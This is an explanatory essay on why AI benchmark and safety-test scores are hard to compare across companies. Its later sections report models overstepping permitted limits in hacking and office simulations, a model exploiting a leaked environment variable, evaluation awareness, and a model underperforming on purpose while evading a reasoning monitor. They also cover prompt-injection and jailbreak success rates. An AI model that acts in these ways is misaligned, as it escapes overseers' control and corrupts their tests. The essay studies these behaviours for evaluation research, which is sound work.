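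Tools have a large effect on knowledge tests, because a model can search for facts it doesn't know. The web page *Humanity’s Last Exam*, which summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 56.8% on HLE without tools and 64.7% with them, a gain of about 8 points. The database LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* records DeepSeek's own figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as 42.7% and 60.0%, a gain of about 17 points. Because the gain varies, readers can't convert a score without tools into a score with tools by adding a standard amount. The tools provided can also vary between tests. Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code, but DeepSeek's model card doesn't specify which tools its model had.

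A limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, also affects how long a model can keep searching. Anthropic let Mythos Preview use up to 3 million tokens in total on HLE. LLM Reference lists another HLE result with the same tools and grader but a limit of 1 million. The lower limit could take many points off the score of a model that works slowly and uses many tokens, though it doesn't affect a model that finishes before reaching it.

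A scaffold can limit how many steps a model takes and how long its commands run. Artificial Analysis tested models on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, using a simple scaffold called mini-swe-agent. It allowed 1,000 steps and kept the default 30-second limit on any command not run in the background. Astra scored 63% and Opus 5.5 scored 59%. Anthropic's table gives Opus 5.5 almost the same score, 58.7%, but gives Astra 68.1%. Astra's lead is therefore about four points in one source and more than nine in the other. A different scaffold could explain this, but with so few tasks, so could chance.

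Artificial Analysis and Anthropic agree much more closely on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test. Artificial Analysis reports 46% for Opus 5.5 and 42% for Astra, and Anthropic reports 45.5% and 42.8%. So different testers can get similar results, but readers can't know in advance which tests this will happen on.

Testers sometimes set up the same benchmark differently because they disagree about what to measure. GDP.pdf tests whether models can answer professional questions about long documents. Its maker, Surge AI, sends each PDF to the model developer's own document-reading feature. Artificial Analysis instead extracts the text and sends it with images of the pages, because it wants to compare the models without the features that companies build around them. This seems right for someone studying models, but a law firm that will upload its contracts through the ordinary product may prefer Surge's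 method. The two testers also use different graders, and Artificial Analysis warns that their scores aren't directly comparable even though the tasks are the same.

Reasoning effort is probably the easiest of these settings to overlook, because it appears as a single word beside the model's name. On the Intelligence Index, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max effort, which cost about ten times as much. That 23-point difference is far larger than its one-point lead over Astra at max.

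The effect of effort also depends on the test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, at both high and max effort. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists Astra at 96.3% on the "xhigh" setting and 96.1% on max. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, each worth about half a point, so that difference is too small to be meaningful.

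Companies don't always use the same effort setting for every model in a table. For FrontierCode 2.0, Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 at xhigh effort with 49.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort with 41.1%. Anthropic labels both settings, but someone who copies only the percentages into a spreadsheet will lose that information.

### How the testers turned answers into a score

Artificial Analysis runs many of its tests three or five times and averages the results. Averaging makes a score more precise without raising it. Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds does raise the score, as it did for the invented company Birch. A model that solves a task half the time will solve it at least once in four independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or 93.75%. It will solve it on all four attempts with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. On a test made up of such tasks, the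 same model could therefore score about 94%, 50% or 6%, depending on whether the scoring rule requires one success, averages the attempts, or requires four successes.

Rules for partial success have a similar effect. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. Artificial Analysis's main measure is the share of attempts that meet every criterion. A model that met each one 90% of the time, independently, would pass only about 25% of its attempts, since 0.9¹³ is 0.25. Its score on the secondary measure, the average share of criteria met, would be 90%. (In practice failures tend to cluster in the same answers, so more than 25% would pass.)

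Some published figures are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether they use the same measure. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 had a strict pass rate of 29.8% on GDP.pdf, but could reach 72.7% with an internal scaffold and 87.6% with Python tools. If all three figures follow the strict rule, tools and scaffolds almost tripled the score, but if the last two are averages over criteria, the change of measure could account for much of the rise.

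The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Anthropic reports two measures from AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the marking criteria, and Opus 5.5 met 61.2%. The test's Elo rating also takes into account how judges rank the models' work against each other, and on that measure Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead, with 1800 against 1785. A company that wanted to favour one model could report only the measure on which that model scored higher.

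Many tests now use an AI model as the grader. Artificial Analysis grades HLE-Diamond with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, while Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.6 to grade Mythos Preview on HLE. A grader might favour models from its own family, so Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies on AA-Briefcase to reduce this risk. The risk is probably smaller on HLE, where the grader only checks a short answer against a key, but the grader can still make mistakes. When Artificial Analysis improved the grading of several tests in August, the same models scored slightly higher.

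Testers also have to decide how to handle questions that a model refuses or a safety filter blocks. Suppose a filter blocks 10 questions out of 100, and the model gets 63 of the other 90 right. Its score is 63% if blocked questions count as wrong and 70% if the tester leaves them out. If the tester passes them to a weaker model that gets 5 right, the score is 68%.

By default, Anthropic's product has Claude Opus 5 answer biology requests that Fable 5.2's filters flag, and Claude Opus 4.8 answer flagged cybersecurity requests. Anthropic tested Fable with these safeguards on unless it noted otherwise, so an older model may have given some of the answers behind Fable's 74.2% on HLE. This is the right measurement for a customer, who would get the same mixture of models, but not for a researcher who wants to know what Fable itself can do.

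Artificial Analysis deals with this by including the arrangement in the model's name, as on its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. The effect can range from small to total. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% on ProgramBench, a programming test, while Fable 5's filters blocked the tasks.

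### Questions the model has seen before

If a test's questions and answers are in a model's training data, the model can repeat an answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model can work out 60% of a test's answers but has memorised a random tenth of them. It will score 0.9 × 60 + 10, or 64%. That four-point increase is as large as the gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra on HLE-Diamond. Contamination is hard for outsiders to detect because they can't search the training data of most leading models.

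Models with web access can also find answers during the test. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it blocked known sources of HLE answers. It then had another model read the transcripts, and marked answers as wrong if Mythos Preview had looked them up. After improving a similar check for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found three more cases and lowered that model's HLE score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The change is tiny, but it shows that the score depends partly on how well the tester catches cheating. Two companies that use different blocklists and detectors therefore aren't running quite the same test.

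Private questions are the usual protection against contamination. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the Intelligence Index. For AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published. Models scored two points lower on average on the new version, although the median drop was only 0.6. The drop may not be due to contamination, because Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones.

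When a test is private, outsiders can't inspect the questions or repeat the test, so they have to trust whoever holds it. Anyone can check a result on a public test such as HLE-Diamond, but developers can also train on the questions, by accident or on purpose.

### Is the gap larger than chance?

Even with identical settings, a small gap between two scores may be due to chance. The standard error of the gap is the typical size of the error that chance produces. As a rule of thumb, the gap should be at least about two standard errors wide before anyone relies on it.

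If two models score 80% and 83% on the same 500 tasks, and we treat the results as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500 + 0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 500), or about 2.45 percentage points. The three-point gap is 1.2 standard errors. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five.

Two models' results on the same tasks aren't independent, because some tasks are easy for both models and others are too hard for both. Item-level results, which record how a model did on each task, allow a calculation that accounts for this. Suppose that both models solved the same 375 tasks and failed the same 60, while the better model alone solved 40 and the other alone solved 25. Only the 65 tasks that one model solved and the other failed matter for the comparison. The difference is 40 − 25 = 15 tasks, and its standard error is about √65,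 or 8.1, so the gap is about 1.9 standard errors.

The scores are still 80% and 83%, but the evidence that the second model is better is now much stronger, though still just short of the usual standard. Readers can't do this calculation if a system card gives only the averages.

The same method gives a rough check on the HLE results. If Anthropic used all 2,500 questions, the 6.5-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about five standard errors, far too large to be chance. The four-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra on HLE-Diamond is about 1.9 standard errors if we treat the results as independent. Item-level results would probably strengthen the evidence for that gap.

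These calculations account only for chance variation. If one model had tools and the other didn't, a gap of five standard errors shows that the two results differ, but not that one model is better. Adding questions makes the standard error smaller but doesn't remove the effect of the tools.

### How often can readers check?

A patient reader could allow for many of these differences if testers disclosed them, but they usually don't. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), which also proposes a reporting format, audited 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results came from 30 organisations, including developers and outside testers.

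The audit's basic unit is a combination of one model, one benchmark and one specific measure, because a benchmark's name is often too vague on its own. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on MATH-500, as measured by Artificial Analysis. Of 50,461 such combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, was missing from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the basic settings also include the evaluation plan and its limits, which were missing in every case.

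Third parties reported more of their test settings than developers did, but still left most of them out. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, third parties' results had an average of 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, compared with 0.0% for developers' results.

Readers can't easily make up for this by checking a second source, because only one party had reported a result for each of 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. Reporting by developers alone was most common (15.1%) for agent benchmarks, where the choice of scaffold and limits leaves the most room for differences.

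Reuel and colleagues give two figures for how often scores disagree when there is more than one reporter, 7.2% and 51.9%, and anyone quoting one of them should know what it is a percentage of. The 7.2% is a share of all the pairs with more than one reporter, roughly 900. The 51.9% is a share of 181 narrower groups, in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. The scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of those groups.

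The figures probably differ because many of the 900 pairs contain no two comparable scores. For example, one organisation might report a model's results on a benchmark's Python tasks and another its results on the Java tasks. These scores can't disagree, so the pair counts towards the total but never towards the 7.2%. The higher figure is more useful to someone with two scores that are supposed to measure the same thing, because it suggests that large disagreements are about as common as agreement. But it can't be applied to all published results, because 181 groups are a tiny part of the record and people may be more likely to retest a model when its first score is surprising.

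The 5% threshold is also crude, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge, because it is the same for every test and ignores sampling error. On a test with 100 questions, two models with a true success rate of 50% would differ by five points or more about half the time by chance, assuming their results are independent. On a test with 10,000 questions, a three-point gap would be more than four standard errors, but the audit wouldn't flag it. Some of the 94 disagreements are probably noise, and some of the 87 apparent agreements may hide real differences.

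The missing settings also call for caution, because the audit measures only what reached its database through automatic converters, leaderboards and volunteer contributions. It could miss a temperature that a developer stated in a footnote on page 150 of a system card. The 0.0% may therefore be somewhat unfair to developers, but a reader who relies on such databases to compare hundreds of models still wouldn't see the setting.

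## Can tests of dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour be compared?

OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory knowledge to help judge whether a model could assist a novice in making a known biological weapon. The Astra card reports that Astra beat the pass mark on three of them, but on raw scores it beat only two. The difference comes from a 60-question test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. The pass mark is 80%, and Astra scored 63.3%. But it declined to fully answer about 16 of the questions, and OpenAI counts those as correct because a model that declines may still know the answer. That raises the score to 90%.

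This is a sensible precaution, and OpenAI publishes both figures. Ordinary benchmarks rarely need such a rule because models seldom refuse tasks like mathematics problems. Safety tests have several other complications, besides the differences in settings that affect every benchmark.

### What makes safety tests different

Testing a helpful-only model avoids most refusals, but that version may be better or worse at the task than the one customers get. On a test of how mutations affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version 0.35. On a test of which animals' cells some bat coronaviruses can enter, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. The Mythos 5.1 card is also unclear about which version produced which score. Anthropic writes that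 it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final snapshot, but two pages later it writes that several automated scores come from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot.

Elicitation matters more in these tests than on a public benchmark, because a low score is supposed to reassure people. OpenAI writes that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", but readers can't judge from this how hard it tried on any one test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers a model that can run as a single agent or as several, and xAI tested the single agent unless it noted otherwise. If several agents working together are more capable, those results understate what the product can do.

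Outsiders can miss flaws in a test when its items are private. In one OpenAI test, the model had to predict which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Some intermediate versions of the model worked this out from an environment variable whose name included "single_true". OpenAI's staff discovered the leak in the transcripts, but nobody outside the company could have found it from the scores. The leak contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

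The human baselines also differ, even within one card. For a test of troubleshooting published lab protocols, OpenAI's pass mark is the 80th percentile score among 19 scientists with PhDs. For a similar test with unpublished protocols, it is the 80th percentile score among 12. For the tacit knowledge test, it is a consensus score, which treats the experts' most common answer to each question as the group's answer. A consensus score can be much higher than the experts' individual scores. If five experts each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, their most common answer, with ties broken at random, will be right about 81% of the time.

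Expert opinion is also part of the evidence itself. Anthropic asks specialists to rate how much a model helps, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). Two of the chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With a panel this small, replacing one person could change the overall result. MCNAIR's outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, encourages Anthropic to expand its human-run tests and to work with third parties on new tests for the CB-2 threshold.

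### How much do the reports disclose?

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting how companies run such tests. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, and leaves out red teaming and trials that measure how much a model helps people. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups:

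1. **Threat relevance:** what danger the test bears on, what result would indicate or rule out that danger, and a sample question with an answer.
2. **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, how the testers wrote the marking criteria, and who or what did the grading.
3. **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques used to get the best performance.
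4. **Performance:** summary statistics, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
5. **Baselines:** who the human participants were and how they scored, or another comparison if human scores would not make sense.
6. **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, forecasts of near-term performance, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements.

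Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as the grading criteria for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by a model, so at most 23 apply to a single test. An assessor marks each one as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Partial credit requires every element on a minimum list, and full credit requires all or most of a longer list as well. If a company withholds a detail for security reasons, it can still get credit by including a statement from a third party that has seen it.

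STREAM measures how well tests are reported, not how good they are, so a poor test with a complete description would score higher than an excellent test kept secret.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. OpenAI's report at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of troubleshooting published protocols, but only 8 of 22 for another test. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19.

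The companies left out different information. All three reported some form of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Google gave confidence intervals for its VCT results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. A report combining the best practice on each criterion would have at least partially satisfied 16 of the 23. This is the most encouraging finding, because it means that between them the companies had already found ways to publish most of this information.

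None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of these: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

The assessors also co-wrote STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their marks. As a precaution, two of them assessed most tests independently (though at first only one assessed Google's), all three settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object. A bigger limitation is that the reports are now old.

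The September 2026 cards show some progress. OpenAI's card gives a pass mark for every biology test and describes the human experts behind most of the marks for novice-level help. Anthropic's card includes the full scale its experts used. The weakest areas have improved less. OpenAI states that three of four tests exceeded their marks and that further laboratory trials might change its verdict of High, but not how many tests would have had to come out differently for the verdict to change.

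### Which tests do the companies share?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices and lists the tests in each company's documents. The table below condenses those lists for the five companies that described dangerous-capability tests in any detail. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research |
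|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | VCT; long virology tasks; evasion of DNA screening; biological sequence design; expert red teaming | Cybench; CyberGym; Firefox 147; a simulated network attack | Trend in overall capability; staff judgement; internal task suites |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | VCT; ProtocolQA, rewritten; tacit knowledge; TroubleshootingBench; protein binding; DNA design | Hacking puzzles; CVE-Bench; Cyber Range; VulnLMP | MLE-Bench; Monorepo-Bench; debugging of internal research; OPQA |
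| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | VCT; LAB-Bench; open-ended questions; red teaming; a laboratory trial | Two "key skills" suites | RE-Bench |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Laboratory debugging; scientific tasks for agents | Hacking puzzles; realistic attacks; social engineering | MLE-Bench; other engineering and research tasks |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | VCT; WMDP; questions on protocols, cloning and scientific papers | Cybench; the cyber part of WMDP | None |
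| Named tests in common | VCT (four companies) | Cybench (two) | MLE-Bench (two) |

No test appears in all five rows. The overlap may be somewhat larger than the table shows, since the sheets describe some of Meta's and xAI's tests without naming them. OpenAI's and Google's tests also partly match, because ProtocolQA is a section of LAB-Bench, but OpenAI made ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions open-ended.

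Companies can also report results under the same benchmark name but use different tasks or definitions of success. Anthropic used 35 of the Cybench challenges. OpenAI chose 30 machine-learning competitions from MLE-Bench and counted a bronze medal as success. A reader would need to know which competitions Meta chose and what it counted as success before comparing its result with OpenAI's.

Companies can use the same test for different purposes. The Chinese company Z.ai reported its GLM-5 model's score of 43.2% on CyberGym as evidence of general ability, while Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess cyber risk. Readers who look only at safety sections would miss Z.ai's figure.

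The overlap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests had changed by September. Both companies now report ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two public tests of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Both also use a test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, in which a model predicts whether variants of a virus shell will package properly. OpenAI changed its ExploitBench scoring to match the public leaderboard more closely, which should make comparisons easier. The two companies still share none of their main tests of AI research ability. OpenAI has also replaced MLE-Bench, which Meta uses, with a revised version that scores a model by its percentile among reference solutions, so the OpenAI and Meta tests now share little more than a name.

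### One test, several versions

VCT is the best case for comparison, because four of the five companies use it and its makers have published human scores. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped develop the test and recommends a particular format. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and the model must pick every true statement from a list and no false ones. The companies have used it like this:

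| Company and model | Questions and format | Human comparison | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 322 questions; pick every true statement | 36 virologists, mean 22.1% | 31%, roughly the 80th-percentile expert |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | The company's updated implementation, with images | The same mean, 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | An early question set; pick one answer | None in the report | Holistic expert judgement, as described for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
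| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Text-only questions | Human baselines | No risk tier assigned |

The choice of format has a large effect on scores. With four statements, a model that guesses has a one in four chance of picking a single right answer, but only a one in 15 chance of picking the right combination. OpenAI used the easier, single-answer format for o3 in 2025 and found no improvement over the older o1, with both scoring 59%. When SecureBio ran both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues point out that the easier test may have hit its ceiling.

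A reader who compared Astra's raw score of 55.8% with o3's original 59% would conclude that OpenAI's models had become slightly worse at virology. Comparisons with human experts can mislead in the same way. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the experts had taken the harder version of VCT and the model had taken the easier one. Reed and colleagues disclosed this in a note, but the mismatch still makes the model look better against the experts than it would if both had taken the same version.

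OpenAI and Anthropic use different thresholds because OpenAI compares its model with a strong expert and Anthropic with an average one. A model that scored 26% would show "notable" capability by Anthropic's threshold but fall below OpenAI's. The difference no longer matters for the newest models, which score far above both thresholds.

Astra has three published VCT scores. OpenAI reports 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with refusals counted as right. SecureBio left out refused questions and reported 57.8%, using a pre-release version with the safety filters off. Leaving refusals out of OpenAI's figures too gives about 60.2% (55.8 ÷ 92.7), so the treatment of refusals accounts for only part of the difference. The remaining gap of about 2.4 points could come from the model version, the settings or chance. A gap that size is within the standard error on 322 questions, which is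 nearly three points.

Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in Anthropic's run, which is two points ahead of Astra or five points behind, depending on which of Astra's scores is used. When Anthropic updated its implementation to support newer reasoning settings, Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these deviations meaningful, which seems right, but then gaps of three or four points between companies aren't meaningful either. VCT can show that the leading models are all well above the average virologist on these questions, but it can't rank them.

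### Refusals, prompt injection and misbehaviour

Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do, which depends even more on the situation the tester chooses. For example, OpenAI builds its main test of whether models refuse harmful requests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. Choosing prompts this way also favours the next model. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and by chance 10 of those prompts are the same. If the tester keeps only the 100 prompts that the older model failed, the older model scores 0% and the newer one 90%.

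The same applies to OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Attacking models wrote them to defeat GPT models, and OpenAI describes the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which helps check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, but Astra still has the advantage of being newer than the prompts. A competitor's model would get some of that advantage too, so comparing its score on OpenAI's set with those of older GPT models wouldn't be fair.

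Safeguards also change the results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The model did better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. Someone who uses the model through another company's software may not get those instructions. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the filters it uses in production, but an outside test of prompt injection used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

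Figures for prompt injection depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, so about 0.2% succeeded. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate was 8.5% when the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 27.0%. If every scenario were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. (Since some scenarios are easier to attack than others, the real single-attempt rate would be higher.)

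A summary of Anthropic's Fable 5 card by the firm Digital Applied (2026) lists a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. How this compares with Astra's 8.5% depends on what the 0.41% is a percentage of. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the result is excellent. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, an attacker with 200 independent tries would succeed about 56% of the time.

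Gray Swan's tests offer a better basis for comparison, since both companies use them. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark. To compare this result with Astra's, a reader would still have to check that both tests used the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards.

With misaligned behaviour, testers don't even agree on the situation to test. Several tests in the Astra card examine whether the model stays within its permitted limits:

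- OpenAI planted vulnerable services beside very difficult hacking tasks, as a temptation to cheat. Astra never attacked them, while GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases at maximum effort.
- In simulated office work, Astra tried to get round a warning or an access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, simulated hard hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, with actions such as planting malicious code in other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

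Astra's rate of overstepping is 0%, 19%, 12% or 0.4%, depending on the scenario and, in the last two cases, on the wording of the instructions. All four figures can be correct, but a company that reported only the first would seem to have a safer model than one that reported only the second. Comparing two models in the same scenario is much more informative, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both scenarios where OpenAI gives rates for both models.

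Companies often use an AI model as a judge to read transcripts and flag bad behaviour, and differences between judges also affect the reported rates. When the behaviour is rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks and the judge catches 90% of those cases. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of the other tasks, the reported rate is about 2.9%. If it wrongly flags only 0.2%, the reported rate is about 1.1%. Two companies testing identical models could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of about 2.6 because of their judges alone.

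A single judge can also be better at detecting misbehaviour in one model than in another. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the monitor judged the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting. But elsewhere in the card, it reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The tests with planted services and office warnings record what the model did, so missed misbehaviour is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

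### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Researchers call this knowledge evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by looking in the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same effort setting. At Astra's maximum effort setting, it found them in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

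Models that behave differently when they suspect a test undermine comparisons as well as individual results. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of situations it believes are real and model B in 6%, and both behave perfectly whenever they suspect a test. If A suspects a test half the time and B a tenth of the time, their measured rates will be 5% and 5.4%, so the more dangerous model gets the better score. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that thinks it is in a toy environment may be more careless than it would be with real data.

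Testers can partly check for the effect. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. So voiced suspicion doesn't explain Astra's advantage in this test. The replay was also fairly realistic. When a judge compared Astra's simulated run with the original, it mistook the simulation for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

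UK AISI had less success. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. UK AISI was still running experiments to find out whether Astra attacked outside targets only when it had worked out that they were fake. If so, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger. UK AISI also noted that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds, so a model's stated belief that its environment is simulated may not be very reassuring.

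Awareness rates are hard to compare because they vary with the scenario and the effort setting, and they count only awareness that the model verbalises. Anthropic writes that awareness in Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". For Claude Sonnet 5, it reported significantly more verbalised awareness than in prior models. A low rate could reflect either little awareness or awareness that wasn't verbalised. Apollo couldn't compare Astra with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Apollo had no access to that model's chain of thought.

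Dangerous-capability tests can also mislead, because they assume that the model is trying to do well. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions on which it had underperformed, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it deliberately underperforms in ordinary tests. But a low score from a model like Astra needs more supporting evidence than the same score from an older one.

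### What has to stay secret?

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. A test question about producing a dangerous virus, or a full account of how testers got the best answer out of the model, may contain information useful to someone trying to make one. OpenAI doesn't publish its detailed weapons scenarios, although it has shared them with trusted third parties. It also withholds the names of products in which Astra found new security flaws, because the makers may not have fixed the flaws yet.

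Contamination is another reason for secrecy. OpenAI thinks that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead broke in using a different one it recalled from the public record. OpenAI then built a private version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. This version measures Astra's skill better, but other companies can't run it unless OpenAI shares it.

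These reasons justify withholding much less than companies leave out. Nobody could build a weapon from the number of questions in a test, the answer format, the model version, the number of runs, the treatment of refusals or the qualifications of the human experts. OpenAI's account of the virus-shell test shows how much a company can disclose. The model receives 5,000 labelled sequences, has access to Python and web search, and predicts results for 1,100 more. A simple baseline scored 0.288 and Astra scored 0.528, against a provisional threshold of 0.600. Another developer with access to the data could run a closely matching test from this account, and readers learn nothing from it about how to make a virus more dangerous.

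Deciding how much to disclose about elicitation is harder. Details of the methods could help attackers or competitors, but without them readers can't tell whether a low score reflects an incapable model or inadequate testing. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This would reassure readers that the testing was competent, but it wouldn't make two companies' scores comparable unless the same body had seen both sets of details and could explain how they differed.

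Sample questions are easier to publish, because a company can remove the name of the pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. A single question also gives future models little to memorise. The tests in Anthropic's Claude 4 report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. One redacted example would have helped readers see whether the set tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

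## Can one company's models be followed from release to release?

A company that compares its new model with its last one can avoid many of the problems of comparing different companies' models, because its staff choose the tests and can run both models under the same conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic do this often enough that readers can usually see how a model differs from its predecessor. Following either company's models for more than a year is much harder, because both companies keep changing their tests and rerun only some of the older models.

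### OpenAI, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, with eight numbered versions in between. Five of these generations appear together in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which gives the share of replies to difficult prompts that contained nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. Some of the results were:

| Type of request | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
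|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.934 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.962 |
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Gore | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.800 | 0.708 |

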